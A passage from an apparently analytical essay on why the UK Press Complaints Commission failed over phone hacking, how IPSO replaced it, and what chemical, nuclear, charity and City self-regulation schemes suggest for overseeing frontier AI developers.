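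In July 2011, when the evidence of widespread hacking was overwhelming, the PCC withdrew this report, saying it could no longer stand by it. Buscombe resigned that month. She later told the Leveson Inquiry that the News of the World's owner had "clearly misled" her and that people had lied to her. According to *Buscombe expresses regret over PCC phone-hacking probe*, she said the whole Commission had accepted the wording but she had never been comfortable with it. She also pointed out that the PCC could not summon editors to give evidence under oath, and said people would have called it useless if it had done nothing.

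She was right about the PCC's limited powers, which help to explain why it did not discover the truth, but not why it published a conclusion. It could have reported that it had only the newspaper's word, that some of the evidence pointed the other way, and that it could not settle the question. In February 2010 the MPs who had seen the email called the PCC's findings "simplistic and surprising". Unlike the PCC, they could summon witnesses, but they had read much the same material and been far more sceptical of it. The AI Security Institute would face a similar choice if a developer gave it limited access to a model and then wanted a favourable report.

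The PCC's criticism of the Guardian is even harder to blame on a lack of powers. In his summary, printed in the Independent, Leveson noted that the PCC rarely investigated standards, and that in this case it condemned the newspaper that had published the allegations.

Tina Weaver, the editor of the Sunday Mirror, was a member of the PCC at the time. According to Prospect, a High Court judge ruling in a civil case against the Mirror's publisher in 2015 concluded that she had known about phone hacking and been involved in it. Editors had to leave the room for cases about their own newspapers, but this rule would not have excluded her from an inquiry into the News of the World. Yet if the PCC had found widespread hacking, it would have had to look at other tabloids next.

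The PCC had also missed an earlier warning. In 2003, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, seized the records of private investigator Steve Whittamore in Operation Motorman. They showed that hundreds of journalists had bought personal information from him, such as unlisted phone numbers and criminal records, and he appeared to have broken the law to get much of it. In 2006 the Information Commissioner published the number of purchases for each newspaper. The PCC issued guidance on the law but did not investigate the newspapers, even though a public authority already had the records and the PCC didn't need to rely on an editor's word. Leveson counted Motorman among the PCC's failures to investigate, along with both hacking inquiries.

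### Leaving, and threatening to leave

Northern & Shell, which owned the Express and Star newspapers, left the PCC in January 2011 by refusing to pay its share to PressBoF. The PCC then stopped handling complaints about the company's titles. The company lost very little and went on publishing, but people with a complaint against the Daily Express no longer had a free way to pursue it. Dawn Neesom, editor of the Daily Star, told the inquiry that her staff still followed the Editors' Code, but nobody outside the company was checking.

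Richard Desmond, who owned the company, and Paul Ashford, its editorial director, said they had lost confidence in the PCC's independence. Ashford called it "a club", run for the benefit of one section of the press. Leveson suspected some special pleading and personal acrimony, and leaving also saved the company its subscription. But Ian Hislop, editor of the satirical magazine Private Eye, gave a similar reason for the magazine never having joined.

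Buscombe told the inquiry that both the Daily Mirror and the Financial Times had threatened to leave after the PCC ruled against them. She accepted that the balance of power in the system might be wrong, but insisted that few editors reacted this way. Lionel Barber, the editor of the Financial Times, testified that the PCC had lost credibility by criticising the Guardian in 2009 and that insiders had dominated it for too long. His newspaper had threatened to leave over an adverse ruling, yet he also thought the PCC was too close to the industry.

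The threat of a newspaper leaving could influence the PCC even if the newspaper stayed. The PCC knew that a member might leave after an adverse ruling, and that it would then lose part of its income and could no longer claim to speak for the whole press. A newspaper that left risked some bad publicity, much of which would have had to come from other newspapers. There is no evidence that the PCC softened a particular ruling for this reason, but such evidence would be hard to find because the effect would appear mainly in cases that it settled or chose not to pursue.

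Newspapers that stayed in the PCC did not necessarily think it was any good. Cathcart (2021), a journalism professor who helped to found the campaign group Hacked Off, quotes David Seymour, a former political editor of the Daily Mirror. In 2006, soon after losing his job, Seymour said that the "party line for all newspapers" was that the PCC was doing a fine job, but he thought it was doing "a hopeless job". Cathcart says the Guardian also kept to the party line at the time. Publishers had good reason to praise a weak regulator if they thought the alternative was stricter regulation.

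### Was it the structure, or was hacking a job for the police?

Leveson avoided blaming individuals and called the problem "systemic". The PCC's defenders replied that hacking was a crime for the police to deal with, and that the PCC existed to handle complaints. Index on Censorship reported that Buscombe told the inquiry people misunderstood the PCC's role. The Society of Editors later denied that Leveson's report had discredited the PCC. Hacked Off responded with ten quotations from the report, published in Inforrm's *Hacked Off, Leveson and the PCC ten criticisms from the report* (2014), including Leveson's conclusion that self-regulation was "run for the benefit of the press not of the public". The quotations establish what Leveson thought, but they do not answer the argument that dealing with hacking was not the PCC's job.

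The police failed too. They had held Mulcaire's notes since 2006 and could search offices and arrest people. They limited the prosecutions that year, largely because terrorism cases took up so much of their time. In July 2009 they decided that the Guardian's article contained no new evidence to justify even a review. It would be unreasonable to expect 16 complaints staff to uncover what the police had missed.

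Phone hacking was a matter for the PCC as well as the police. The Editors' Code banned journalists from intercepting phone messages, and the PCC's articles of association covered invasions of privacy in how newspapers obtained material. The PCC could have left the crime to the police and still asked whether the News of the World was fit to keep vouching for its own conduct.

A stronger argument is that the PCC failed because it was a complaints body. It relied on people coming forward, and someone whose voicemail a journalist has hacked usually doesn't know. A complaints system can deal with an inaccurate article because the victim can read it, but it is almost useless against misconduct that leaves no trace in print, however independent its members are.

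The PCC only handled complaints, but the Leveson Inquiry found that it presented itself to the public as a regulator. In 2010 it assured MPs that its powers were effective and its sanctions had "real impact". Publishers used its existence as an argument against legislation, and Wakeham openly said that they had hired him to help prevent it. The PCC would have done less harm if it had never published its two reports on hacking, which in Leveson's view gave "false comfort" to policymakers and the public.

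Leveson's diagnosis is harder to test because the PCC had several structural faults at once. Comparing it with the two more successful regulators helps separate those faults.

| | PCC | ASA | Takeover Panel before 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the industry write the code? | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Did people from the industry help decide cases? | Yes | Yes, as a minority | Yes |
| Could it legally demand documents? | No | No | No |
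| Could a firm escape its rulings by leaving? | Yes | No | No |
| Who could punish an offender? | Only the offender's own publisher | Media owners | Banks, brokers and their associations |
| Was there a legal backstop? | No | From 1988 | Yes, through financial regulators and licensing |

The first three rows are much the same for all three bodies, so none of those features alone can explain the PCC's failure. The PCC differed from the other two because publishers could leave it and nobody else would punish those that stayed and misbehaved. These differences look like the best explanation of its weakness over twenty years. They also help explain its small budget and the choice of friendly chairmen, since publishers that disliked a stronger PCC could have left.

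The hacking inquiries need a further explanation, because the PCC never got as far as punishing anyone. A gatekeeper can act only on what a regulator finds. If every newsagent in Britain had promised to stop selling newspapers that the PCC condemned, they would still have sold the News of the World in 2009, and might have had doubts about selling the Guardian. The Takeover Panel also compares less favourably with the PCC here. It took almost thirteen years to bring a case over the secret share purchases at MWB, even though it had gained legal powers before the purchases began.

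Newspapers did have potential gatekeepers, because they needed wholesalers and shops to sell them and companies to advertise in them. None of these had agreed to act on the PCC's rulings. In July 2011 Ford and several other large advertisers withdrew from the News of the World within days of the Milly Dowler story, and its owner closed the newspaper that week. Advertisers could therefore hurt a newspaper badly, but they were responding to the Guardian's reporting and public anger rather than to a PCC ruling.

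A formal arrangement of this kind would have been dangerous. If a bank refuses to act for a bidder, the main harm is a lost deal. If shops and advertisers boycott a newspaper on a regulator's orders, readers may lose a source of news, and a government that could influence the regulator could silence its critics. Publishers had selfish reasons for keeping the PCC weak, but they were also right that a penalty strong enough to frighten the News of the World could have threatened a newspaper that was telling the truth.

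## What replaced the Press Complaints Commission

Newspaper publishers closed the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in September 2014 and replaced it with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). They had drafted much of its design by July 2012, four months before Leveson published his report on the phone-hacking scandal. In 2013 Parliament passed a law to push publishers into a stronger system, but ministers never brought the law into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Publishers had some reason to expect that the law would not take effect, because politicians had been threatening them with legislation since 1952.

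### Sixty years of last chances

The first Royal Commission on the press, in 1949, wanted a council with a code of conduct and a fifth of its members from outside the industry. A bill from the MP C. J. Simmons pushed publishers into creating the General Council of the Press, but they included no outside members. According to the Leveson Inquiry, Simmons warned that MPs would bring forward a similar bill if the council failed.

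In 1962 a second Royal Commission, under the former Labour minister Lord Shawcross, recommended that Parliament create a statutory council if the press industry had not reformed within two years. The first outside members joined the industry's own council in 1963.

Publishers conceded less when they faced no deadline. In 1972 a committee on privacy under Sir Kenneth Younger asked newspapers to print rulings against them as prominently as the original articles. The Press Council ignored this request but added four outside members, though industry members still outnumbered outsiders two to one. In 1977 a third Royal Commission suggested that Parliament might eventually have to act. The Council rejected five of the commission's twelve proposals outright, including a written code, which the first commission had wanted 28 years earlier.

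Sir David Calcutt's first report, in 1990, gave the new PCC 18 months and said Parliament should step in if newspapers did not comply overwhelmingly with the PCC's rulings, if they flouted its code on a large scale, or if standards collapsed. In his second report, in 1993, he judged the PCC a failure and called for a statutory Press Complaints Tribunal that could investigate without a complaint, order newspapers to print apologies and stop them publishing material that broke its code.

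Stephen Dorrell, one of the ministers responsible, told the Leveson Inquiry that John Major's government had "argued itself to a standstill" over what to do. Major said he had a shrinking majority and more urgent problems, such as Britain's exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. The appointment of Lord Wakeham, a former Conservative cabinet minister, to chair the PCC also gave hesitant Conservative MPs a reason to wait. In 1995 the government rejected the tribunal and backed Wakeham's reforms.

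Wakeham found the threat of legislation useful. Chris Smith, then the culture secretary, recalled that when Wakeham was negotiating a stricter code with editors after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, he asked the government to "keep up some external pressure" on him so that he could get more out of the editors. Smith thought newspapers behaved better for two or three years and then slipped back.

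Harker, Street and Cross argue in *‘Moving in concentric circles’?* (2016) that Leveson made this history look too repetitive. They find that the inquiries up to 1977 arose more from concern about who owned newspapers than about how journalists behaved. The first was hardly a threat. In July 1946 Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, assured the Cabinet that he did not expect an inquiry to lead to legislation, because publicity would be enough to end bad practices. But this objection doesn't apply to Calcutt, whose reports were about journalists' conduct and whose warning was explicit.

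### The Royal Charter and section 40

Leveson wanted the industry to set up its own regulator again, but with a separate body to check that it was independent and effective. The government created that body, the Press Recognition Panel, in October 2013 by Royal Charter (a formal grant from the Crown). The Panel approves regulators that meet the Charter's criteria, but does not handle complaints or judge articles. Publishers can choose whether to join an approved regulator.

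Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 was meant to give newspapers a financial reason to join an approved regulator. In an English civil case, the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a newspaper that had not joined would normally have had to pay the costs of someone who sued it, even if the newspaper won, while one that had joined would normally not have had to pay them, even if it lost. Judges could have made exceptions, for instance where this would be unfair.

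Suppose each side spends £100,000 on a libel case. A newspaper outside the system could have paid both sides' costs, £200,000, even if it proved its story true, while a newspaper inside the system that lost could have paid its own costs of £100,000 plus damages.

Parliament had passed this threat into law, but section 40 could not take effect until a minister brought it into force. According to Street, Harker and Cross in *Public Inquiries and UK Press Regulation* (2025), the Conservative government considered doing so and decided against it. The government also cancelled the second part of Leveson's inquiry, which was to cover newspapers' relations with the police and politicians. It did introduce a milder incentive, which protects members of an approved regulator from exemplary damages, the extra sums courts award as punishment. The Media Act 2024 then repealed section 40.

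The Press Recognition Panel has only ever approved one regulator, Impress, and its *PRP Annual Recognition Report* (2025) notes that no national newspaper has joined it. The Panel is still operating, and in October 2026 it asked for evidence on how well press regulation was working (*PRP launches Call for Information*, 2026).

### IPSO and the PCC compared

In *IPSO*, Ramsay and Barnett (2021) compared IPSO's governing documents with the plan the industry had sent to Leveson in July 2012, which he had rejected. They divided the plan into 84 components and found about three-quarters of them in IPSO's documents. IPSO was nevertheless stronger than the PCC on paper.

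| | PCC | IPSO |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with publishers | No | Yes |
| Fines | No power | Up to £1 million |
| Investigations into standards | Informal inquiries that relied on editors' cooperation | A formal power, with conditions |
| Source of money | Publishers, through PressBoF | Publishers, through the Regulatory Funding Company |
| Author of the code | A committee led by editors | A committee led by editors |
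| Major newspapers outside | Express and Star titles from 2011 | The Guardian, Financial Times, Independent and Evening Standard |

The contract matters most because it gives IPSO a legal basis for demanding cooperation and money from a publisher, but no publisher has to sign one. IPSO (2025) reported having more than 100 member publishers with over 1,800 titles, and Ramsay and Barnett estimated that it covered 90 per cent of national newspapers by circulation. The publishers that stayed out handle complaints themselves.

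IPSO has never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (May 2026). It also has no power to make a newspaper apologise. Yet it has kept a panel ready to carry out standards investigations, and by October 2025 it had announced the hiring of nine new panel members.

Ramsay and Barnett blame the phrase "serious and systemic", which the industry inserted at a late stage. IPSO normally needs to believe that a publisher's failures may have been both before it can open an investigation. This test can exclude a single terrible article or a long run of smaller errors. In 2025 IPSO found 12 breaches by the Telegraph titles, the most of any news brand, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication. Two involved faulty sums behind the claim that one in 12 people in London was an illegal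 migrant. IPSO did not open a standards investigation in response to any of the breaches.

The Jewish Chronicle was a harder test for IPSO. Critics had called for an investigation of the newspaper since 2021, according to Press Gazette's *IPSO decides not to launch Jewish Chronicle standards investigation*. In September 2024 the Chronicle withdrew several articles about the war in Gaza after reports that a freelance journalist had fabricated material. In one, the journalist had written that the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar planned to smuggle himself and Israeli hostages into Egypt. IPSO met the newspaper's managers three times and reviewed its procedures with them, Press Gazette reported. It concluded that the Chronicle had acted decisively by removing the articles and apologising, and did not open a formal investigation.

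*Professor Arday, IPSO and the Press*, by the media law professor Wragg (2026), offers a simpler explanation. It argues that IPSO is afraid to use its powers because offended members would leave, as Northern & Shell left the PCC. This is plausible, but Wragg gives no example of a publisher threatening to leave. It also explains the Jewish Chronicle case poorly, since losing one small weekly would hardly have damaged IPSO, although larger publishers might have disliked the precedent.

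The complaint figures are less damning than they first appear. IPSO reported that 68 per cent of its investigations in 2025 ended favourably for the complainant. The Press Recognition Panel replied that the true share was below 4 per cent. Both figures seem to be based on the same 246 cases, of which IPSO upheld 53 and the two sides settled 193. IPSO apparently divided these by the 364 complaints it had investigated, excluding duplicates, while the Panel divided them by all 6,284 complaints that IPSO had rejected or assessed.

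The Panel also criticises IPSO for upholding fewer than 1 per cent of complaints, but many people may complain about the same article. In 2025, seven articles in The Spectator attracted 469 complaints. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) publishes rulings on a similarly small share of the complaints it receives. The Panel is not neutral, since it wants publishers to leave IPSO or reform it.

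The absence of any IPSO fine is stronger evidence, though it isn't conclusive. The Takeover Panel cold-shouldered nobody for its first 24 years, and most of the City still obeyed it. But the Panel's staff were intervening in bids during those years, whereas IPSO mostly deals with articles after newspapers have printed them. IPSO has fewer chances to prevent a breach, so it needs a credible penalty more than the Panel did.

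### Why governments backed down

Major and his successor, Tony Blair, both told the Leveson Inquiry that they had feared antagonising the press. Several newspapers formed the Free Speech Network to coordinate their opposition to Leveson. Street and colleagues think newspapers' power to intimidate politicians and resist inquiries matters at least as much as any weakness in the inquiries themselves.

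They also looked at Conservative and Labour manifestos from 1945 to 2010. Only one winning party's manifesto mentioned press regulation, and it promised only to monitor the PCC. Politicians may have kept quiet out of fear, or because few people choose a government for its policy on newspaper complaints. In 2012, 58 per cent of people polled by YouGov backed Leveson's recommendations, so public support was not lacking.

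A public inquiry is also a weak way to make a threat, because it disbands after it reports and nobody then has the job of checking whether the government acts. Street and colleagues cite the Institute for Government, a think tank, which blames this lack of follow-up for how little many inquiries achieve. But ministers did bring Calcutt back to check on the PCC, and he told them plainly that it had failed, so better follow-up would not have settled the argument in Cabinet.

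Calcutt's tribunal could have stopped a newspaper from publishing a story, and even some of the press's fiercest critics thought he had gone too far, so fear was not the only reason to hesitate.

### The case against state involvement

England stopped licensing printers in 1695, and many journalists see any official approval of the press as a step back towards licensing. Newspapers investigate the people who would write the law. A minister facing an embarrassing story would benefit from a regulator that could delay it, fine its publisher or bankrupt a small newspaper. Even a scrupulous government would leave these powers to successors who might abuse them.

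An ordinary majority in Parliament could repeal the law that protects the Royal Charter, although supporters say that politicians cannot interfere with the regulator directly and that changing the Charter itself requires a two-thirds vote. Membership is also not really voluntary if refusing it exposes a newspaper to ruinous legal costs. Under section 40, a rich man with something to hide could have sued a local newspaper over a true story, knowing that the newspaper would probably have to pay his lawyers even if he lost, and many editors would have dropped the story as a result.

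Phone hacking was already a crime, and people could already sue for libel and breach of privacy. On this view, the scandal called for better policing, and newspapers that had hacked nobody should not have had to accept a new regulator. A PCC that could impose heavy fines might also have imposed one on the Guardian in 2009.

The argument over press regulation continued after section 40 was repealed. *Why Hugh Grant is the last person Burnham should listen to* (Dinnage, 2026) describes the actor's campaign for tougher regulation as an attempt to censor newspapers.

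These objections are very strong against Calcutt's tribunal and strong against section 40. They are weaker against the Press Recognition Panel alone, which never looks at an article before publication and cannot punish a newspaper. Ofcom has legal powers over television news, yet broadcasters still investigate governments. The free-speech argument also does not explain why IPSO has never opened an investigation, because publishers gave it that power themselves.

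### What an unfulfilled threat does

A threat of statutory regulation can work without being carried out. Advertisers who feared a statutory regulator in 1974 quickly gave the Advertising Standards Authority a levy and an independent chairman, and the statutory regulator never came. With the press, by contrast, Calcutt judged that publishers had fallen short of what was required, and the government still did nothing.

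An example with invented figures shows what publishers could learn when a government does not legislate. Suppose they think the government is equally likely to be serious or bluffing, and that a serious government would legislate 80 per cent of the time after a failed trial, while a bluffing one never would. They would then put the chance of a statute after a failed trial at 40 per cent. If the trial fails and no statute follows, the chance that the government was serious falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. If they expect the same attitude next time, they should put the chance of a statute after another failed trial at about 13 per cent.

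The firm in the earlier example joined a code only if it put the chance of a statute above 30 per cent, so one empty threat would be enough to change its decision. Real publishers would also have to reassess that chance under each new government, and AI developers can judge the threat of a British AI law by the earlier plans that lapsed.

Publishers kept self-regulation after 1995 and after the repeal of section 40. A voluntary regulator still gave them an argument against legislation, and a weak regulator served that purpose while demanding little of them. When the threat of legislation is empty, a voluntary scheme may therefore keep plenty of members but leave them no reason to accept rulings that hurt them.

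The threat could still return. In August 2026 Jason Arday, a former Cambridge professor, died after weeks of newspaper coverage of his academic record. Wragg cites a count of 249 articles in 22 days and calls the coverage disproportionate. A reader, Simon Carne, objected that a total across many publications does not show that any one of them did wrong. This is a difficulty for a regulator that judges each newspaper separately.

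A poll for the campaign group Good Law Project found that 54 per cent of adults favoured stronger independent regulation (*Jason Arday*, 2026). The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said the government was "not neutral" about protecting the public (Taylor, *Nandy says UK Government is 'not neutral' amid press regulation call*, 2026). Publishers had seen similar levels of public support and similar ministerial warnings before.

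The government had already proposed that June that online platforms make "trustworthy" news publishers easier to find, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube*. Ministers had not decided who would qualify. If they required membership of an approved regulator, publishers would have a commercial reason to join one, but the state would also be helping to decide which newspapers people see.

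## Evidence from other industries

Comparing the Takeover Panel, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) and the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) cannot prove a general rule. Anyone who compares them already knows that two succeeded and one failed, and will always find some difference between the successes and the failure, whether or not it affected the outcome.

A comparison of only three regulators can easily mislead. Suppose that six features have no effect on a regulator's success, and that each is present or absent at random with equal probability. A given feature has a one in eight chance of being present in both successes and absent from the failure. The chance that at least one of the six matches all three outcomes in this way is about 55 per cent. With seven regulators instead of three, that chance falls below 5 per cent.

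More cases therefore help, although the features of real regulators don't vary randomly and independently as coin tosses do. The choice of cases is also still biased, because people write much more about regulators that became famous or collapsed in public than about schemes that firms quietly abandoned or never managed to start.

Four other schemes each test a different feature. The American chemical industry ran a scheme with almost no penalties. American nuclear operators shared the consequences of each other's accidents. British charities replaced one non-statutory regulator with another, and investment firms in the City of London ran regulators backed by law.

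### Chemicals: a scheme without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

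Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

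King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government. They weighted these emissions by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

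Firms that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members, and members did not improve faster than other firms. After 1990, non-members increased their annual rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points and members by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that some firms joined to hide poor performance, because outsiders who could not judge a company's plants might take membership as a sign of good conduct.

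The study is stronger evidence that membership failed to help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each firm's progress with that of the rest of its branch of the industry, members again improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for permanent differences between firms. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully.

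Later research found that membership had a larger adverse effect on pollution but reduced accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction, but only 0.66 accidents when they used another method.

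Firms may have worked harder to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, because accidents attract more attention and hurt every company in the industry. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the damage one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry created its scheme. The scheme may therefore have protected the industry's reputation better than it protected the environment.

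Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that this had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. However, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King listed impartial checks among the features of effective schemes.

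One possible reason is that an inspector can confirm a company has the right procedures without finding out whether it pollutes less. Outside testers of AI could make the same mistake if they checked a developer's safety paperwork but not its models.

### Nuclear power: when one accident hurts everyone

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict government ones. That December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. His title refers to the operators' position after the accident, when a disaster at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

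The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), which drew on Rees's book, studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then wrote a report.

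INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why on the spot. A plant that scored 5 had to shut down, but none had since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants that had scored 1.

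INPO kept its plant grades from the public, but the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see them and charged plants with better grades less. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so the companies setting the premiums would also share the cost of a badly run plant. A company that left INPO had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had tried.

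INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which could close a plant. When INPO found serious problems at a plant, it told the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several of the owner's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

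The industry's performance improved greatly. James Ellis, then INPO's president, gave the figures in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010). A typical reactor's output had risen from 63 per cent of its maximum in the 1980s to 91 per cent. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none on average, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six.

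INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and owners earned more from a reactor that ran without interruption. Every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody could compare members with non-members as King and Lenox had done for the chemical industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, complained that INPO had not inspected some plants rigorously enough, and asked whether the industry's money compromised INPO.

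Shared exposure alone does not explain INPO's success either. Operators were already exposed to each other's accidents before 1979. A 1975 law even required them to help pay for a major accident at another company's plant (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). But they would pay only after an accident, and they did not create an effective regulator until one happened. Rees found that before Three Mile Island each company had behaved like an "island unto itself".

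Chemical companies also shared a reputation, and the Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people, yet the scheme they produced was much weaker. King and Lenox attribute the difference partly to the nuclear industry having fewer companies and to government regulation limiting competition between them. They also stress the role of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A shared reputation seems to give companies a reason to start a scheme, but not enough reason to follow its rules when doing so is expensive.

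### Charity fundraising: one more chance without a statute

The Fundraising Standards Board handled complaints about how British charities asked for money. Charities joined voluntarily, and their trade body, the Institute of Fundraising, wrote the fundraising code. In 2015 the Daily Mail and the Mail on Sunday raised concerns about some charities' methods, and the minister for civil society, Rob Wilson, commissioned a review. Its leader, Sir Stuart Etherington, was chief executive of the National Council for Voluntary Organisations, which represents charities.

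His review called the Board "ineffective in regulating fundraising" and said it had lost the confidence of the public and charities, UK Fundraising reported. It also found the Board too close to the industry, according to Osborne Clarke's *Etherington report proposes new fundraising regulator*. Some people wanted a statutory regulator. He preferred to give self-regulation one last chance, partly because it was cheaper and more flexible, as Solicitors Journal's *A significant change in fundraising?* explains.

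The Fundraising Regulator replaced the Board in July 2016. It took over the code from the Institute, so fundraisers no longer wrote their own rules. The review had also proposed stronger penalties and a levy on organisations that spent at least £100,000 a year on fundraising. The regulator would be able to name offenders, order them to stop a practice, send their staff for training and require approval of their future campaigns. A committee of MPs would check progress after 18 months. That committee later said the proposals "do not go far enough", because charities' trustees also had to change their behaviour (reported in UK Fundraising, 2016).

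This was a bigger change than newspaper publishers made when they replaced the PCC, because editors still led the writing of their own code. The government also had an easier job with charities than with newspapers, because charities depend on public goodwill and have no front pages on which to attack a minister. A 2016 Act gave ministers a reserve power to make charities register with a regulator, so the threat did not depend on Parliament passing a new law.

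The new regulator was still operating a decade later, but its survival is little evidence of whether charities obey rulings that hurt them. In 2018 it was still putting effort into collecting a levy that remained formally voluntary, according to Withers' *The Fundraising Regulator reaches its second birthday* (2018). Etherington, who had designed the system, later said in the Fundraising Regulator's own *Five years of effective regulation* that it had proved self-regulation could work.

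### The City's self-regulating organisations

The Financial Services Act 1986 made it a crime to run an investment business in Britain without authorisation. Most firms got authorised by joining a self-regulating organisation, which its members paid for and helped to run. There were five of these organisations at first, covering different kinds of business such as stockbroking, fund management and life insurance sales, and mergers had reduced them to three by the mid-1990s. The Securities and Investments Board supervised them under powers delegated by the government.

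This was co-regulation, with formal powers far stronger than any in press regulation. An organisation could fine or expel a member, and an expelled firm had to close unless it had authorisation from elsewhere.

The organisations still failed to prevent two major scandals. From 1988, salespeople persuaded many employees to leave or not join good workplace pension schemes and buy worse personal pensions instead. Firms eventually paid more than £10 billion in compensation. In 1991, after the publisher Robert Maxwell died, it emerged that hundreds of millions of pounds had gone missing from his companies' pension funds. The fund managers' organisation had authorised firms that looked after the money.

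In May 1997 the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that a single statutory regulator would take over. He argued that dividing the work between the Board and the organisations was inefficient, confused investors and left it unclear who was responsible. Many financial groups had also grown to combine banking, insurance and investment, so they answered to several regulators. The Board became the Financial Services Authority that year and received its full powers in December 2001, under a new Act.

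Strong penalties and the near-impossibility of leaving were therefore not enough. One reason may be that customers often could not see the harm, since someone who bought a bad pension in 1988 might not find out for years. The Takeover Panel, which stayed outside this system, survived in the City over the same years. In a takeover, two well-advised sides watch each other closely and complain to the Panel immediately.

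But the failure of the self-regulating organisations does not prove that a purely statutory regulator would have done better. The Financial Services Authority, a statutory regulator, had its own failures in the banking crisis, and Parliament abolished it in 2013.

An American scheme from the same crisis is closer in form to the AI Security Institute's (AISI) work, because a public body supervised firms that had volunteered. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a voluntary programme for the largest investment banks and let them assess their own risks. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", as the oil spill commission recounts.

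### What holds across the cases

| Scheme | Cost of leaving | Who could punish a firm | What the regulator could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Loss of trade association membership | The association, which never expelled anyone in the period studied | Mostly firms' own assessments, until 2005 | No sign of less pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | Possible loss of insurance | The NRC, the insurer and other operators | The inside of every plant | Much better safety record |
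| Fundraising Standards Board | Low | The Board, weakly | Mainly complaints | Replaced in 2016 |
| City self-regulating organisations | Loss of authorisation | The organisations and the Board above them | Members' records and complaints | Replaced by a statutory regulator |

INPO has the best record of the four schemes. Under INPO, the Takeover Panel and the ASA, but not the PCC, outsiders could punish a firm, and the firm could not easily escape by leaving the scheme. All three also had some public authority behind them, though the ASA gained this late. The City's self-regulating organisations had all of these advantages and still failed, so the features may be necessary but are clearly not sufficient.

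Access to evidence helps to explain the difference. INPO's inspectors walked around the plants, and the Panel's staff follow bids as they happen. The City's organisations and the PCC missed serious misconduct until the damage was large. The pattern has exceptions, since the Panel was slow to act over MWB and outside certification did not noticeably improve Responsible Care.

Independence from the industry does not always matter as much as Leveson's criticism of the PCC suggests. INPO's board consisted of senior industry executives, mostly chief executives, yet INPO helped to remove the management of a member company. Publicity is not essential either, since INPO works without it. Agreement is probably easier among a small number of firms, but the PCC failed even though there were few national newspapers, and the ASA works despite dealing with a vast number of advertisers.

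These seven cases cannot show which feature matters most, because the features that help tend to occur together. INPO had a strong regulator behind it, a shared insurer, few members and little competition between them, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of these. Some of the results are also disputable. If the Fundraising Regulator turns out to have secured compliance mainly by naming offenders, outside punishment will look less important than it does now.

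### The closest match for frontier AI

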